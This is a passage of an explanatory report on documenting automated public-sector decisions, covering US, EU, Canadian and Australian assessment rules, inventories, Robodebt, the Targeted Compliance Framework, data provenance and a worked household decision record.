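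The impact assessment must describe the system's purpose, its benefits compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, the likely effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and the schedule for reassessment. It must also include comments from an agency reviewer who did not help develop the system, and the signature of the person who accepts the risk. That person must receive the reviewer's comments before signing, and so cannot later claim to have been unaware of a problem the reviewer raised. Nobody had this role in HMRC's Child Benefit scheme.

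Small, temporary pilots are exempt from these duties if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The same officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year. The memorandum does not cover national security systems or software that only follows rules people wrote, so a test like HMRC's would fall outside it. It also gives the public no rights, so a claimant cannot go to court merely because an agency skipped its assessment.

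The phrase "a principal basis" leaves the most room for argument. An agency can say that a flag only starts an investigation and that the decision is based on the investigator's findings. That is plausible if the investigator looks for new evidence, but it would have been false in HMRC's rollout, where staff relied on the match alone. An agency that makes this claim should have to show, from its case records, what officials examined besides the flag.

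### Who met the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the seven practices or stop using the systems concerned. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the trade news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done.

The Department of Labor replied that it had met every requirement and had paused or discontinued anything that fell short. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses. It retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment, where the requirements do not apply. NASA's spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but the agency's inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review and that staff were still developing the monitoring. The State Department gave no information about appeals for either of its remaining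 high-impact uses.

Some agencies changed how they classified their systems. The Department of Energy, for example, reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as not high-impact, which is easy to defend for a general office tool. It was also one of the few agencies with a waiver, which covered a document search tool even though the department did not consider that tool high-impact. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had posted no update. Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024.

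The deadline led agencies to stop or reconsider some systems. However, the reports came from the agencies themselves, and a completed field in a report does not show how good the test or training behind it was.

### Fundamental rights in the European Union

Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the EU's AI Act as product safety legislation at heart, and many of its duties fall on the company that supplies a system. Article 27 instead places a duty on the organisation that uses it. Before a public body first uses a high-risk system, other than one for critical infrastructure, it has to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. It must describe:

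- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific harms they may suffer
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

The public body then sends the results to a national regulator and enters a summary in an EU database. Police and migration authorities enter theirs in a part of the database that is closed to the public. The public body does not calculate a score or need the regulator's approval.

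Article 27 addresses a claimant's concerns more directly than Canada's scoring does, because it requires the agency to name the people at risk and say what it will do for them. But in similar cases it lets the agency rely on an earlier assessment or on one from the vendor. A vendor cannot know whether a particular benefits office will give the flags to experienced investigators or to temporary staff, so the office should at least write the part about who will handle them.

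A vendor can treat a system in a listed area as not high-risk if the system performs only a narrow or preparatory task and does not profile people. A model that scores claimants usually profiles them, so this exception should be harder to use than the American one.

The law firm Shumaker's summary, *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), reports that EU governments adopted the postponement of the high-risk duties on 29 June 2026. The duty in Article 27 is among those postponed, so it is too early to know whether public bodies will take more care over their answers than American agencies have.

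### What happened to the American entries

US agencies also have to publish an annual inventory of their AI uses, answering a questionnaire about each one. In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) followed the entries from 2023 to 2025, as the total grew from 710 to 3,611. Since entries had no permanent identifiers, the researchers matched them by title, description and office, and checked uncertain pairs by hand. They linked 1,332 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories, but may have missed some that an agency had renamed.

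In 2024, agencies labelled 272 of the linked uses as affecting rights or safety. A year later, 228 were in the new high-impact category and 44 were not. Agencies labelled 16 of the 44 "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", which requires a written justification. They labelled the other 28 "not high-impact", which moves a system further from scrutiny but requires no justification, and they gave no reason for 18 of these.

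The written justifications were often no more informative. Agencies supplied 109 in the 2025 inventory, but only 69 different texts. All 32 from the Department of Justice repeated a sentence beginning "Does not produce an output that serves as a principal basis". One of these was for LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial service for looking people up. The department described Accurint's outputs identically in 2024 and 2025, but after the label changed, it no longer had to answer a question about impact assessment that it had left blank in 2024.

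Some of these changes may be correct, since agencies may have been overcautious in 2024. Readers cannot tell which ones, because the entries seldom discuss the particular system. Within the Department of Justice, the Office of Justice Programs classified PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, as high-impact, but the Bureau of Prisons did not.

Agencies left the question about potential impacts blank for 102 deployed uses that stayed in the high-impact category, about 45% of such uses. The VA accounted for 94 of these, and it filled in its risk-management fields after the April deadline, so some of the gaps reflected unfinished work. Only 18% of entries reported established training for the staff who used the outputs. OMB also dropped two questions from the 2024 form, on whether documentation was available for review and whether the AI could act without direct human involvement.

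The most troubling changes were to answers about systems that had apparently stayed the same. Homeland Security used the Hurricane Score to manage immigration cases, and admitted that an inaccurate score could lead to stricter requirements for a person. In 2024, the department listed false positives and bias as risks and described a process for contesting an outcome. In 2025, it listed only false positives, removed country of origin from the list of demographic features, and said that the law ruled out an appeal. It did not explain these changes. The department retired the score in July 2026, but people whose cases it affected may still need to know how it worked.

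### Canada's register

Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025, with 409 systems from 42 institutions. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, found that departments use 86% of them internally, mostly to work more efficiently. The entries cover details such as a system's capabilities, data sources and vendor, but reveal little about officials' discretion, training or handling of uncertain outputs. The researchers conclude that the register makes the systems visible without making them contestable.

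That criticism is fair for systems that affect decisions about people, but less so for a tool that summarises internal documents, where there may be nothing to contest. The two can be hard to tell apart. Visa officers use Canada's triage model, so it could pass for an internal tool, but it sorts applications from the public. A register would be more useful if each entry stated whether the system's output can affect a decision about a person and, if so, linked to the impact assessment.

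### What the paperwork is worth

The best argument for assessments is that they make officials consider awkward questions while the system is still easy to change. If HMRC had been under a duty like Canada's to update an assessment when a system changes, someone there would at least have had to write down how moving the payroll check might affect eligible claimants. The duty would probably not have revealed the longer search period, because nobody had planned that change.

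Public lists also help outsiders find systems to examine. According to Tech Policy Press' *Five Findings from an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security*, the department's inventory disclosed almost 200 AI uses that the public had not known about before December 2024. The department had shut down several programmes by the end of that year, including one that tried to detect fraud in asylum applications. It is unclear whether having to disclose the programmes contributed to their closure.

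The agency that wants to use a system usually rates the system's risk itself, and a lower rating means less work for the agency. Staff can answer most of the assessment's questions with a sentence that would fit any system. Even a careful assessment describes what the agency expects to happen in general, so it cannot show whether an official checked a particular claimant's payslips before stopping payments. Assessments are worth requiring, but they are evidence only of the agency's plans, and a court or auditor should look elsewhere to find out what it did.

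The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments document complaints, unexpected impacts and every *override* (an official's decision to depart from the system's recommendation), and use these records to find and correct problems. If the assessment before use predicted few errors but officials overrode a third of the outputs, the department would have to explain the difference.

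### Fields to carry forward

That comparison works only if parts of the assessment reappear in later records. Das and colleagues recommend using permanent identifiers and recording why each reclassification happened, including whether the system, the criteria or only the record changed. They also want inventories to distinguish unanswered questions from those that no longer apply. The table extends this to the records of individual decisions.

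| Field in the assessment | Where the agency needs it later |
|---|---|
| System identifier, with the date and version of the assessment | Every decision record |
| Risk level before and after any deduction, and the reason for any change | System documentation and public inventory |
| The decision that the output may support | Instructions to staff |
| Known gaps in the data | Decision record and notice to the person |
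| Expected error rate, and the group it is a percentage of | Audits after launch |
| The human check the agency promised | Record of what the official examined |
| Each planned safeguard, with a responsible person and a due date | Approval to launch, and audits |
| Reviewer's comments, waivers and the signature accepting the risk | File for a court or auditor |

The version matters because the questionnaires change as well as the answers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat previously used a form with a maximum of 126 risk points, so a score of 30 was 24% of the maximum. On the current form, the same score is 18%.

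The agency also has to keep old versions of the entry, since a link to the latest one may mislead. Someone challenging a 2024 decision that involved the Hurricane Score could follow that link to the 2025 entry, read that the law allows no appeal, and never learn that at the time of the decision the department had described a way to contest the outcome.

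## Documenting the rules, the model and the data

An old version of an assessment is useful only if the agency also knows which software it was running at the time. Two Australian benefit programmes show how much harm an agency can do when nobody can trace its software back to the law.

### From a line of law to a line of code

Several people translate a statute before software applies it. Legislators write a condition, and policy staff interpret it in guidance. Analysts turn the guidance into *business rules*, which are precise instructions such as "if income is above the limit, refer the case", and programmers turn those into code. Any of them can change the meaning without intending to. *Traceability* is the ability to follow the links between these layers in either direction. For the invented housing benefit agency, the links might look like this:

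| Layer | Income limit | Choosing cases to check |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Regulation 14(2): a household of three may earn up to €2,200 a month | Regulation 31: the agency may check any award |
| Policy | Guidance 6.3: back pay and expenses do not count as income | Guidance 9.1: check the awards most likely to be too high |
| Business rule | Rule 112: if countable income is above the limit, refer the case to an officer | Rule 140: if the model's score is 0.60 or more, refer the case to an officer |
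| Software | Income check, version 4.1 | Screening model, version 2.3 |
| Data | Employers' monthly reports to the tax office | Results of investigations, 2021–2024 |
| Test case | €2,350 including €200 of expenses: no referral | A score of exactly 0.60: referral |

The income column shows that the software cannapply the guidance. The guidance excludes expenses, but employers report a single total, so the software will fail the test case and an officer has to ask for payslips. Someone reading only the code would miss this problem, because the code compares the two numbers correctly.

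The link from law to code matters most when the law changes, because staff need to find every rule, screen and letter that depends on the old wording. An outsider usually needs to trace the link in the other direction, from the rule that stopped a payment to the legal authority for it. If a rule has no legal basis on record, it may be purely technical, such as an instruction to retry a failed connection, or the agency may have no power to apply it.

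For a model, part of this link is a person's judgement. No regulation specifies the 0.60 threshold, so the documentation has to identify the official who chose it and state her reasons.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australian federal agencies, recommends in *Automated Decision-making* (2025) that agencies cite the relevant section of the Act beside each business rule and arrange the rules in the same order as the Act so that people can compare them. Policy staff should also help to write and run test cases, because publishing the rules does not prove that the code follows them. The tests should be repeated after every modification and based on the legislation, because software tested against the business rules can pass every test even if those rules misstate the law.

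### The Targeted Compliance Framework

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in July 2018, penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or fail to meet other conditions of their benefit. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy and the computer system, while another agency, Services Australia, pays the benefit. Jobseekers collect demerit points, and after five points and two reviews of their ability to comply, they can enter a penalty zone. They lose one week's payment for their first failure in that zone and two weeks' payment for their second. After a third, they lose the benefit and have to wait four weeks and apply again.

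Until April 2022, an official who found that a jobseeker had persistently failed without a reasonable excuse "must" impose the penalty. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", and officials also had to consider whether cancelling the benefit was an appropriate response in that person's circumstances. But the software stayed the same, and it cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) concludes that these cancellations were unlawful. They affected 964 people before DEWR paused them in July 2024.

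The Ombudsman's investigation shows how two agencies missed the effect of a one-word change. DEWR told Services Australia that the new wording would add flexibility but that it did not want to change any processes. Services Australia asked for more detail and said a meeting was "critically important". After the meeting, DEWR wrote that it understood there would be no impact on Services Australia. Services Australia could not later produce any record of its own analysis. DEWR's policy team assumed that the lawyers understood the automation, and the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood the amendment.

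A register linking section 42AF(2) of the Act to the cancellation rule would have shown staff which rule to examine. It might not have been enough, because everyone involved believed the process would stay the same and could have entered "no change needed". Staff should therefore have to record in the register what the new wording requires an official to do, and which step of the process allows the official to do it. The process had no such step between recording the failure and cancelling the payment.

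Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR received draft advice in March 2024 but continued the cancellations until July.

In December 2024, DEWR hired the consulting firm Deloitte to examine whether the whole system followed law and policy. According to Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Final Report* (2025), DEWR supplied documents listing more than 370 business rules but had not consistently linked them to a legal or policy basis. The documents also mixed rules about jobseekers with rules that only kept the software running. DEWR had no diagram of the whole process. Staff had to use the software and related records to reconstruct how the system had handled a particular person's case.

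Deloitte also received no record of human decisions where the Act required the department's Secretary or a delegate to decide. Officials did make some decisions, since the Commonwealth Ombudsman describes them entering their findings about excuses into the system. But they did not consider whether to cancel, and a central record of their decisions could have revealed this omission much earlier.

Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), a shorter companion to the report, covers three incidents that DEWR called "IT defects" and that harmed at least 1,326 people:

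- Two errors dating from 2018 wrongly applied demerits, suspensions and cancellations, affecting 1,165 people.
- While repairing those errors, DEWR introduced another that wrongly penalised 73 people.
- A separate flaw moved 88 people towards penalties although they no longer had a fifth demerit point and were still waiting for an assessment.

Deloitte objected to the word "defect" because, in two of the three incidents, the code did what its designers had specified, but they had translated the policy wrongly. Checking the code against the specification would not have found these errors, which is a good reason to follow the Ombudsman's advice and test from the legislation. Deloitte attributed the faulty repair partly to tangled code and partly to how DEWR did *regression testing*, repeating earlier tests after a change to check that nothing else has broken.

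It is unclear when DEWR discovered the original errors. Deloitte gives the date as July 2023, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman reports that DEWR's IT staff had identified in April 2020 an error affecting the same number of people. A change record should therefore include the date someone first reported the fault, as well as the date it was repaired. Without the first date, a reviewer cannot tell how long the agency kept making decisions with software it knew to be faulty.

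DEWR also had trouble stopping the system. In September 2024, it paused cancellations for people who had failed to get back in touch with employment services within four weeks, but 45 more people lost their payments anyway. The department blamed its internal processes. An agency that suspends a rule needs to record when the software actually stopped applying it, and check afterwards that nobody was affected during the suspension. If staff cannot change the software at once, the Ombudsman's guide suggests alerting officials and switching off the affected part.

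DEWR resumed those cancellations on 26 October 2026, along with suspensions for refusing work, and expects to resume the other paused penalties in early 2027. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, the department's Secretary, Simon Duggan, writes that cancellations for persistent failures will remain paused until the necessary safeguards are in place, including human involvement where the law requires it. DEWR is now mapping, documenting and testing every process that might affect a person's payment. This would have been much cheaper to do in 2018, before staff had added years of fixes.

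### False references in the review

Deloitte's review had its own traceability problem. In August 2025, a journalist told DEWR that the report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who had confirmed that neither existed. Correspondence that DEWR (2025) released under freedom of information law shows that Deloitte had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and acknowledged that this had probably contributed to the errors. DEWR had agreed to the use of AI tools to analyse the system's code but said that nobody had told it AI had caused the false references. It demanded the return of the final instalment of A$97,587.11.

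The review criticised the department for failing to link its rules to the law, but some of the review's own errors concerned the law. Emails in a second release by DEWR (2025) show that the report attributed to the judge in *Amato*, a test case about automated benefit debts, a quotation that does not appear in her orders. In describing the framework, the statement of assurance cited sections 42UC to 42UO of the social security Act, where DEWR's staff found no content.

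On 1 July 2025, before publication, a DEWR official sent Deloitte a list of formatting problems in the references, mainly broken links and missing page numbers. After the journalist's enquiry, staff checked the statement's references one by one. They marked a reference to an article by Terry Carney as accurate, but Deloitte later changed the journal named in it. Checking that an article exists is quicker than checking its details, and neither check shows that the article supports the sentence citing it.

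Deloitte issued corrected versions on 26 September and added an account of the approved AI use to the report's methodology. In Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), its chief executive admitted that the firm had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

Deloitte maintains that the corrections do not affect its findings. That is plausible for the findings about DEWR's system, which rest on the department's documents, the code and interviews. The Ombudsman also investigated the unlawful cancellations separately. Deloitte's position is harder to assess for claims that rely on academic work. The June statement cited one of the non-existent books and Carney's article as examples of the literature Deloitte had reviewed. The September version cites nine works in the same place, and readers cannot tell whether the reviewers used them to reach their conclusions or found them afterwards.

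DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) changed again on 3 February 2026. Its notice gives the reason only as "to address identified corrections" and does not list the corrections. Anyone who relies on the report now has to specify which of three versions they mean. A short log of the old text, the new text, the reason for each change and the person who approved it would have helped.

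### What to fix for each release

Agencies need similar discipline for their software. A *release* is a version that an agency puts into use. Before that happens, staff should save a record of it that nobody can alter afterwards:

| Item | Contents |
|---|---|
| Version | Identifiers for the code, business rules and model, with each change since the last release and the reason for it |
| Training data | Sources, period covered, how staff labelled cases, which cases they excluded and how they split the data for testing |
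| Validation results | Test data, date, error rates with the group each is a percentage of, and any failed tests |
| Threshold | The value, the alternatives considered and the expected results of each |
| Approval | Who approved the release, what she had read, any conditions and the legal advice |
| Dates | When the law took effect, when the software went live and when the agency withdrew it |

Idaho built its budget tool from a fraction of its records, and a later reviewer needs to know about exclusions like this. Amsterdam failed to reproduce its original data split, which is a reason to save the split itself as well as a description of it. Staff can also save a *hash* of each file, a short code calculated from the contents. If someone later changes the file, recalculating the hash will give a different result.

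The threshold should have its own entry because changing it can affect thousands of people without any change to the model. At 0.60, the invented agency's model flags 5,000 households, of which 1,000 have been overpaid. Suppose that at 0.70 it would flag 3,000, of which 800 have been overpaid. The higher threshold would spare 1,800 correctly paid households an investigation but miss another 200 overpaid ones. The share of correct flags would rise from 20% to about 27%. Either threshold may be reasonable, depending on how much an investigation burdens a family and how much money is at stake, but an official who sees only "threshold: 0.60" does not know that there is a choice to make.

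Agencies often need an old version of the rules after they have replaced it. Suppose the housing benefit limit for a household of three rises from €2,200 to €2,300 on 1 June, and on 10 June an officer decides a claim for April. She needs the April limit, but the system is already running the new version. The Commonwealth Ombudsman therefore recommends that systems be able to run earlier versions of the rules for backdated decisions. This also allows *replay*, which means running the same version on the same inputs to see whether it produces the same output.

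Release records are most likely to lapse during urgent repairs. Deloitte found that DEWR had often written fixes directly into the program instead of changing the rules it was designed to read, leaving thousands of lines of duplicate or conflicting code. DEWR had no dedicated budget for maintaining the system, and fully documenting every repair would probably have been unrealistic. But a programmer can write down in a few minutes what she changed, why, and which rule it affects, and a colleague can complete the tests the next day.

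### How Robodebt averaged people's incomes

An agency can document its code fully and still give it data that don't measure what the calculation requires. Australia's Robodebt scheme used such data from 2015 to 2019, when it compared the income that benefit recipients had reported with their tax records. The benefit depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax records often covered a whole year. When people did not supply more detail, the system divided the total evenly across the period.

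Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, loses her job, and receives benefits for the second half. She correctly reports no earnings while on benefits.

| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| On benefit | No | Yes |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Apparent undeclared earnings per fortnight | Not applicable | A$1,000 |

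Her annual earnings are 13 × A$2,000, or A$26,000. Dividing by 26 gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system infers that she hid A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefit, or A$13,000 in total. Under a simplified rule that reduces the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, she appears to have been overpaid by A$450 each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, that creates a debt of A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

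The tax record and the division were both correct. Averaging would have given the right answer for someone with the same job and pay all year. But many people receive benefits because their work has stopped or varies, so the method was least reliable for the people the agency applied it to. Checking the formula alone would have missed the problem because, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) noted, the debt calculation had not changed, but the information fed into it had.

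When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that debts based on averaging might not comply with the legislation. The proposal that went to the cabinet in 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the need to change the law. In 2018, an outside law firm concluded in draft advice that the method was unlawful, but the department never had the advice finalised, and the scheme continued for more than a year.

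The Commission recommended that the public service adopt standards for documenting important decisions and discussions, and that agencies make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts. Both would help, but agencies also have to link legal advice to the release it concerns. The approval for that release should state what question the lawyers answered, whether their advice is final and who has read it. If the advice is still a draft, someone should have to set a date for finishing it and justify using the system in the meantime. Under that rule, DEWR would have had to do this in March 2024, when it received the draft advice on its cancellations.

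### Recording where a figure came from

Data *provenance* is the record of where a piece of data came from, who changed it and what they derived from it. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web, published PROV, a common model for provenance. PROV has three basic parts. An *entity* is a thing, such as a file, a figure or a letter. An *activity* uses entities or produces new ones. An *agent* is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened. PROV also defines relations between them, such as "used", "was generated by", "was derived from" and "was associated with".

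The woman's Robodebt debt could have this provenance record:

| Step | Entity used | Activity | Entity produced | Responsible agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employer's payroll | Annual reporting | Earnings of A$26,000 for the year | Employer |
| 2 | Annual earnings | Division by 26 | 26 estimates of A$1,000 | Benefit agency |
| 3 | Estimates for fortnights 14–26, and her own reports | Comparison | Apparent undeclared earnings of A$13,000 | Benefit agency |
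| 4 | Apparent undeclared earnings | Benefit calculation | Debt of A$5,850 | Benefit agency |

Anyone tracing the debt backwards would see at step 2 that nobody had reported earnings of A$1,000 in any fortnight. An ordinary database might instead store the estimates in a column called "fortnightly income", where they would look just like figures from payslips.

PROV describes how someone produced a figure, but not whether the method was lawful or the figure true. The Australian government could have kept a complete provenance record of every debt it raised under Robodebt without making its method lawful. But a tribunal could have rejected those debts more easily, because the records would have shown the income averaging.

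A record of every operation on every piece of data would be expensive to keep and almost unreadable. An agency should concentrate on documenting the steps that change what a figure means, such as averaging, filling in missing values or turning "no return found" into "lives abroad". The record of an individual case can then refer to these entries without repeating them.

### Matching people across databases

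Matching records from two databases always changes the meaning of the data. It involves inferring that both records concern the same person, and usually also inferring what the second record shows about that person. A US operation against foreign students in 2025 had problems with both inferences.

In mid-March 2025, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) compared about 1.3 million student records with the National Crime Information Center database, which police forces across the country use. A senior official, Andre Watson, described the operation under oath on 29 April in *Patel v. Lyons*, a case brought by one of the students. *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics, summarises his testimony. The comparison produced about 16,000 matches, of which staff discarded some 9,600 as false. DHS sorted the remaining 6,400 by charge and outcome and sent spreadsheets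 to the State Department, which revoked about 3,000 visas. The State Department then sent DHS lists of those visas and of others that had already expired, and told it to terminate the students' records in SEVIS, the government's database of foreign students.

It is not surprising that 60% of the first matches were wrong, given the number of comparisons. Suppose a police database covers 10 million people, and two unrelated people agree on the fields compared only once in a billion pairs. Comparing 1.3 million students with everyone in the database involves 13 trillion pairs, so about 13,000 of them would match by coincidence. An agency therefore has to record how many comparisons it made, as well as how closely the two records agreed. Agreement on a rare surname and an exact date of birth is much better evidence than agreement on a common surname and a year of birth.

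Even a correct match could mean very little. The police database includes dropped charges, minor infractions, missing persons and crime victims' contacts with the police, and police data also reflects past policing. The match correctly identified the plaintiff, Patel, but he had only a speeding ticket, which he had disclosed when he applied for his visa, so the government learned nothing new.

Watson testified that DHS had reviewed the matches case by case, but AIP notes that it remains unclear whether this spared anyone. A provenance record could resolve this by showing who examined each match, what they opened and which cases they removed. It would also show that the two departments had relied on each other. The State Department worked from DHS's spreadsheets, and DHS then terminated records on the State Department's instructions, so each could name the other as the source of the decision.

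DHS reactivated the SEVIS records on 25 April, but according to AIP the State Department did not restore the visas. The next day, DHS issued a new policy allowing it to terminate a student's record after confirming that the State Department had revoked the visa. This check does not test whether the match behind the revocation was sound. On 22 May, a judge in another case barred DHS from reversing the reactivations.

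For each match it relies on, an agency should keep:

| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| Fields compared, with the values in both records | A person can point out a wrong birth date or a shared name |
| Strength of the match, and the minimum the agency accepts | An official can treat a weak match with more caution |
| Number of records compared and matches rejected | An auditor can estimate how many false matches remain |
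| Date of each source and of the comparison | A charge may have been dropped since |
| What each source covers and leaves out | An official can judge whether a missing record means anything |
| What the matched record shows, in its own words | "Speeding ticket" does not become "criminal record" |

The main weakness in HMRC's suspension of Child Benefit was the incomplete coverage of its flight data. Unlike the US officials, who drew conclusions from a record they had found, HMRC drew conclusions from the lack of a record of the claimant's return flight. A missing record is good evidence that an event didn't happen only if the source would almost certainly have recorded it, and HMRC's flight data was far from that complete.

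Small gaps in the data can make most of an agency's matches wrong. Suppose 100,000 claimants leave the country, 2,000 stay away and 98,000 come back, but 3% of the returns are missing from the data. The agency will find no return for the 2,000 who stayed away, or for 2,940 who came back, so only about 40% of its matches will be correct. These figures are invented, but the result is close to the 38% of suspended claimants whom HMRC confirmed as ineligible.

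Simon Pilbrow's family flew both ways through Heathrow, so the lack of ferry and land-border data cannot explain why the record of their return from Vienna was missing. To find the cause, HMRC would need the departure record, the fields it used to look for a return, and the airlines and dates for which it had complete data. Staff could then tell whether the airline had sent no record, the Home Office had lost it, or the matching program had failed to link it to him. They could also look for other families with the same gap before stopping their payments too.

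## Writing the record of a single decision

The decision record should include the details HMRC would need to trace the error in Simon Pilbrow's case, because general documentation of the matching program would not contain them.

Brandes would keep such a record only for *unsettled* matters, which can't be answered by looking at the facts or mechanically applying an agreed rule, and considers a log entry enough for anything else. Brandes counts a computed rule's output as unsettled if people can dispute the choice of rule, but an agency could still argue that its software had settled the matter and skip the record. HMRC could easily have argued this about its 12-week rule. For government, writing a record for every adverse decision is safer.

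### Ten questions and the readers who need them

Brandes tests each of the ten questions by imagining a record that answers only the other nine. A question stays on the list if, without its answer, a reader could not explain the decision, see its limits, re-derive it or challenge it. Brandes wrote the questions for any kind of decision, so the second and third columns below apply them to benefits.

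| Question | What the agency records | Who loses what without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What did someone assert, and who? | The claim about the household, and the person or program it came from | The claimant does not know what to dispute |
| 2. Why was it not already settled? | Missing or conflicting evidence | A later official treats a doubtful finding as certain |
| 3. On what material did the agency decide? | Each source, with its date, and the model's output | An auditor cannot find other cases that relied on the same bad file |
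| 4. Who or what decided? | The official or system, and the power to decide | A court cannot tell whether the decision was authorised |
| 5. Under which rule, and how did they apply it? | Rule version, threshold and reasons | A court cannot judge whether the reasons justify the result |
| 6. What was the result, and where and how long does it hold? | Outcome, amount, start and end dates | Payment staff may leave a suspension in place too long |
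| 7. What does the decision not establish? | Conclusions that the evidence does not support | Another agency reads a suspension as proof of fraud |
| 8. What must stay true for it to hold? | Facts it depends on, and when to recheck them | The agency does not notice that its grounds have gone |
| 9. Can someone re-derive it? | Saved inputs, and any judgement that nobody can repeat | An auditor cannot tell a faulty calculation from a judgement |
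| 10. On what grounds and where can someone challenge it? | Useful evidence, address and deadline | The claimant sends the wrong documents, or sends them too late |

Listing what a decision does not establish can make an unsupported penalty harder to defend. Michigan's MiDAS did not distinguish fraud from innocent mistakes, so on its own it could show only that something in a claim looked wrong. If each accusation had included the sentence "nobody has examined whether the claimant intended to mislead us", the state would have found a 400 percent penalty hard to defend.

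Official guidance suggests some additions to the record. The Commonwealth Ombudsman wants a statement of reasons to explain why the official chose the decision over the available alternatives. For a suspension, the obvious alternative is to contact the claimant first and keep paying in the meantime. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development must tell people who is accountable for an automated decision about them. If the law or fraud prevention rules out a full explanation, *About MSD's Automated Decision-Making Standard* requires staff to state which details they have withheld and why. The standard covers only decisions made without substantial human involvement, but this information is just as useful to a claimant when an official decides.

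The record should also point to the reasons for the threshold. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) gives the example of a payment that scores 0.72, just under a bank's review threshold of 0.75, and later turns out to be fraudulent. Replaying the decision would produce 0.72 again, confirming that the software worked as designed, but it would not show whether the model had misjudged the payment or the threshold was wrong for payments of that type. Solozobov argues that many logging systems keep enough information to repeat a decision but not enough to judge it. The argument is based on the design of fraud detection systems, not a survey of them, but it applies to any agency that acts on a score.

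### A full record for one household

Suppose the invented agency has released version 2.4 of its screening model and raised the threshold to 0.80. Irena Novak receives housing benefit for herself and her young son. On 3 March, the model gives her household a score of 0.83, partly because an electricity company's file lists a second adult at her address. The next day an officer suspends her benefit and creates this record:

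| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | HB-01877. Decision issued 4 March 2026, 15:05. Record created 15:20 |
| Claim (1) | A second adult, Pavel Novak, lives at 14 Canal Street. The officer inferred this from the electricity file after the model flagged the case |
| Why unsettled (2) | Ms Novak's application of 12 January lists one adult. Nobody has asked her about the difference |
| Material (3) | The application; the electricity file, last updated 9 November 2023; a score of 0.83, calculated with two adults |
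| Decided by (4) | Officer 27, who has delegated power to suspend awards |
| Rule and reasons (5) | Regulation 32: the agency may suspend an award while it resolves a doubt about who lives in a household. A second income could put the household above the limit. Model 2.4, threshold 0.80 |
| Alternatives | The officer considered phoning Ms Novak first, but expected no time for this before the April payment run |
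| Result (6) | Benefit of €410 a month suspended from 1 April, for no more than 60 days |
| Does not establish (7) | That Mr Novak lives there now or has an income, or that Ms Novak meant to mislead the agency |
| Depends on (8) | The electricity file being current. Officer 27 will check by 18 March |
| Re-derivation (9) | The agency has saved the inputs and can replay the score. Nobody can replay the officer's judgement that the file justified a suspension |
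| Challenge (10) | Evidence that Mr Novak lives elsewhere, to the appeals desk by 3 April, by post, email or phone |
| Withheld | How much weight the model gives its other inputs, to prevent fraud. The appeals tribunal may see this |

The agency's letter to Novak names Pavel and gives the date of the electricity file. She phones on 10 March to explain that Pavel is her brother, who moved out in December 2023, and emails a copy of his tenancy agreement.

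Staff first rerun the model on the saved inputs and get 0.83 again, so they know they have the right model and data. Then they change only the number of adults, from two to one. The score falls to 0.61, which is below 0.80, so the corrected household would not have been flagged. They cancel the suspension before it takes effect and add a dated correction with both scores to the record.

The lower score shows that the old file caused the flag, but it does not prove that Novak is entitled to her benefit. The tenancy agreement removes the officer's separate reason for the suspension. Someone who saw both scores but not the threshold could not tell whether the error had made any difference, because a score of 0.61 would still have been a flag under the agency's old threshold of 0.60.

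The record does not make the agency look good. An officer relied on a file more than two years old and did not make a phone call that would have settled the matter. But because the record identifies the file, staff can look for other households whose electricity data is equally old, and a manager can ask why officers have no time to phone before a payment run.

Many systems would keep something closer to this:

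> Case HB-01877. Score: 0.83. Date: 3 March 2026. Outcome: suspended.

A reader of this version could not answer any of the following:

- Was 0.83 above the threshold, and which version of the model produced it?
- Which fact raised the score, and how old was it?
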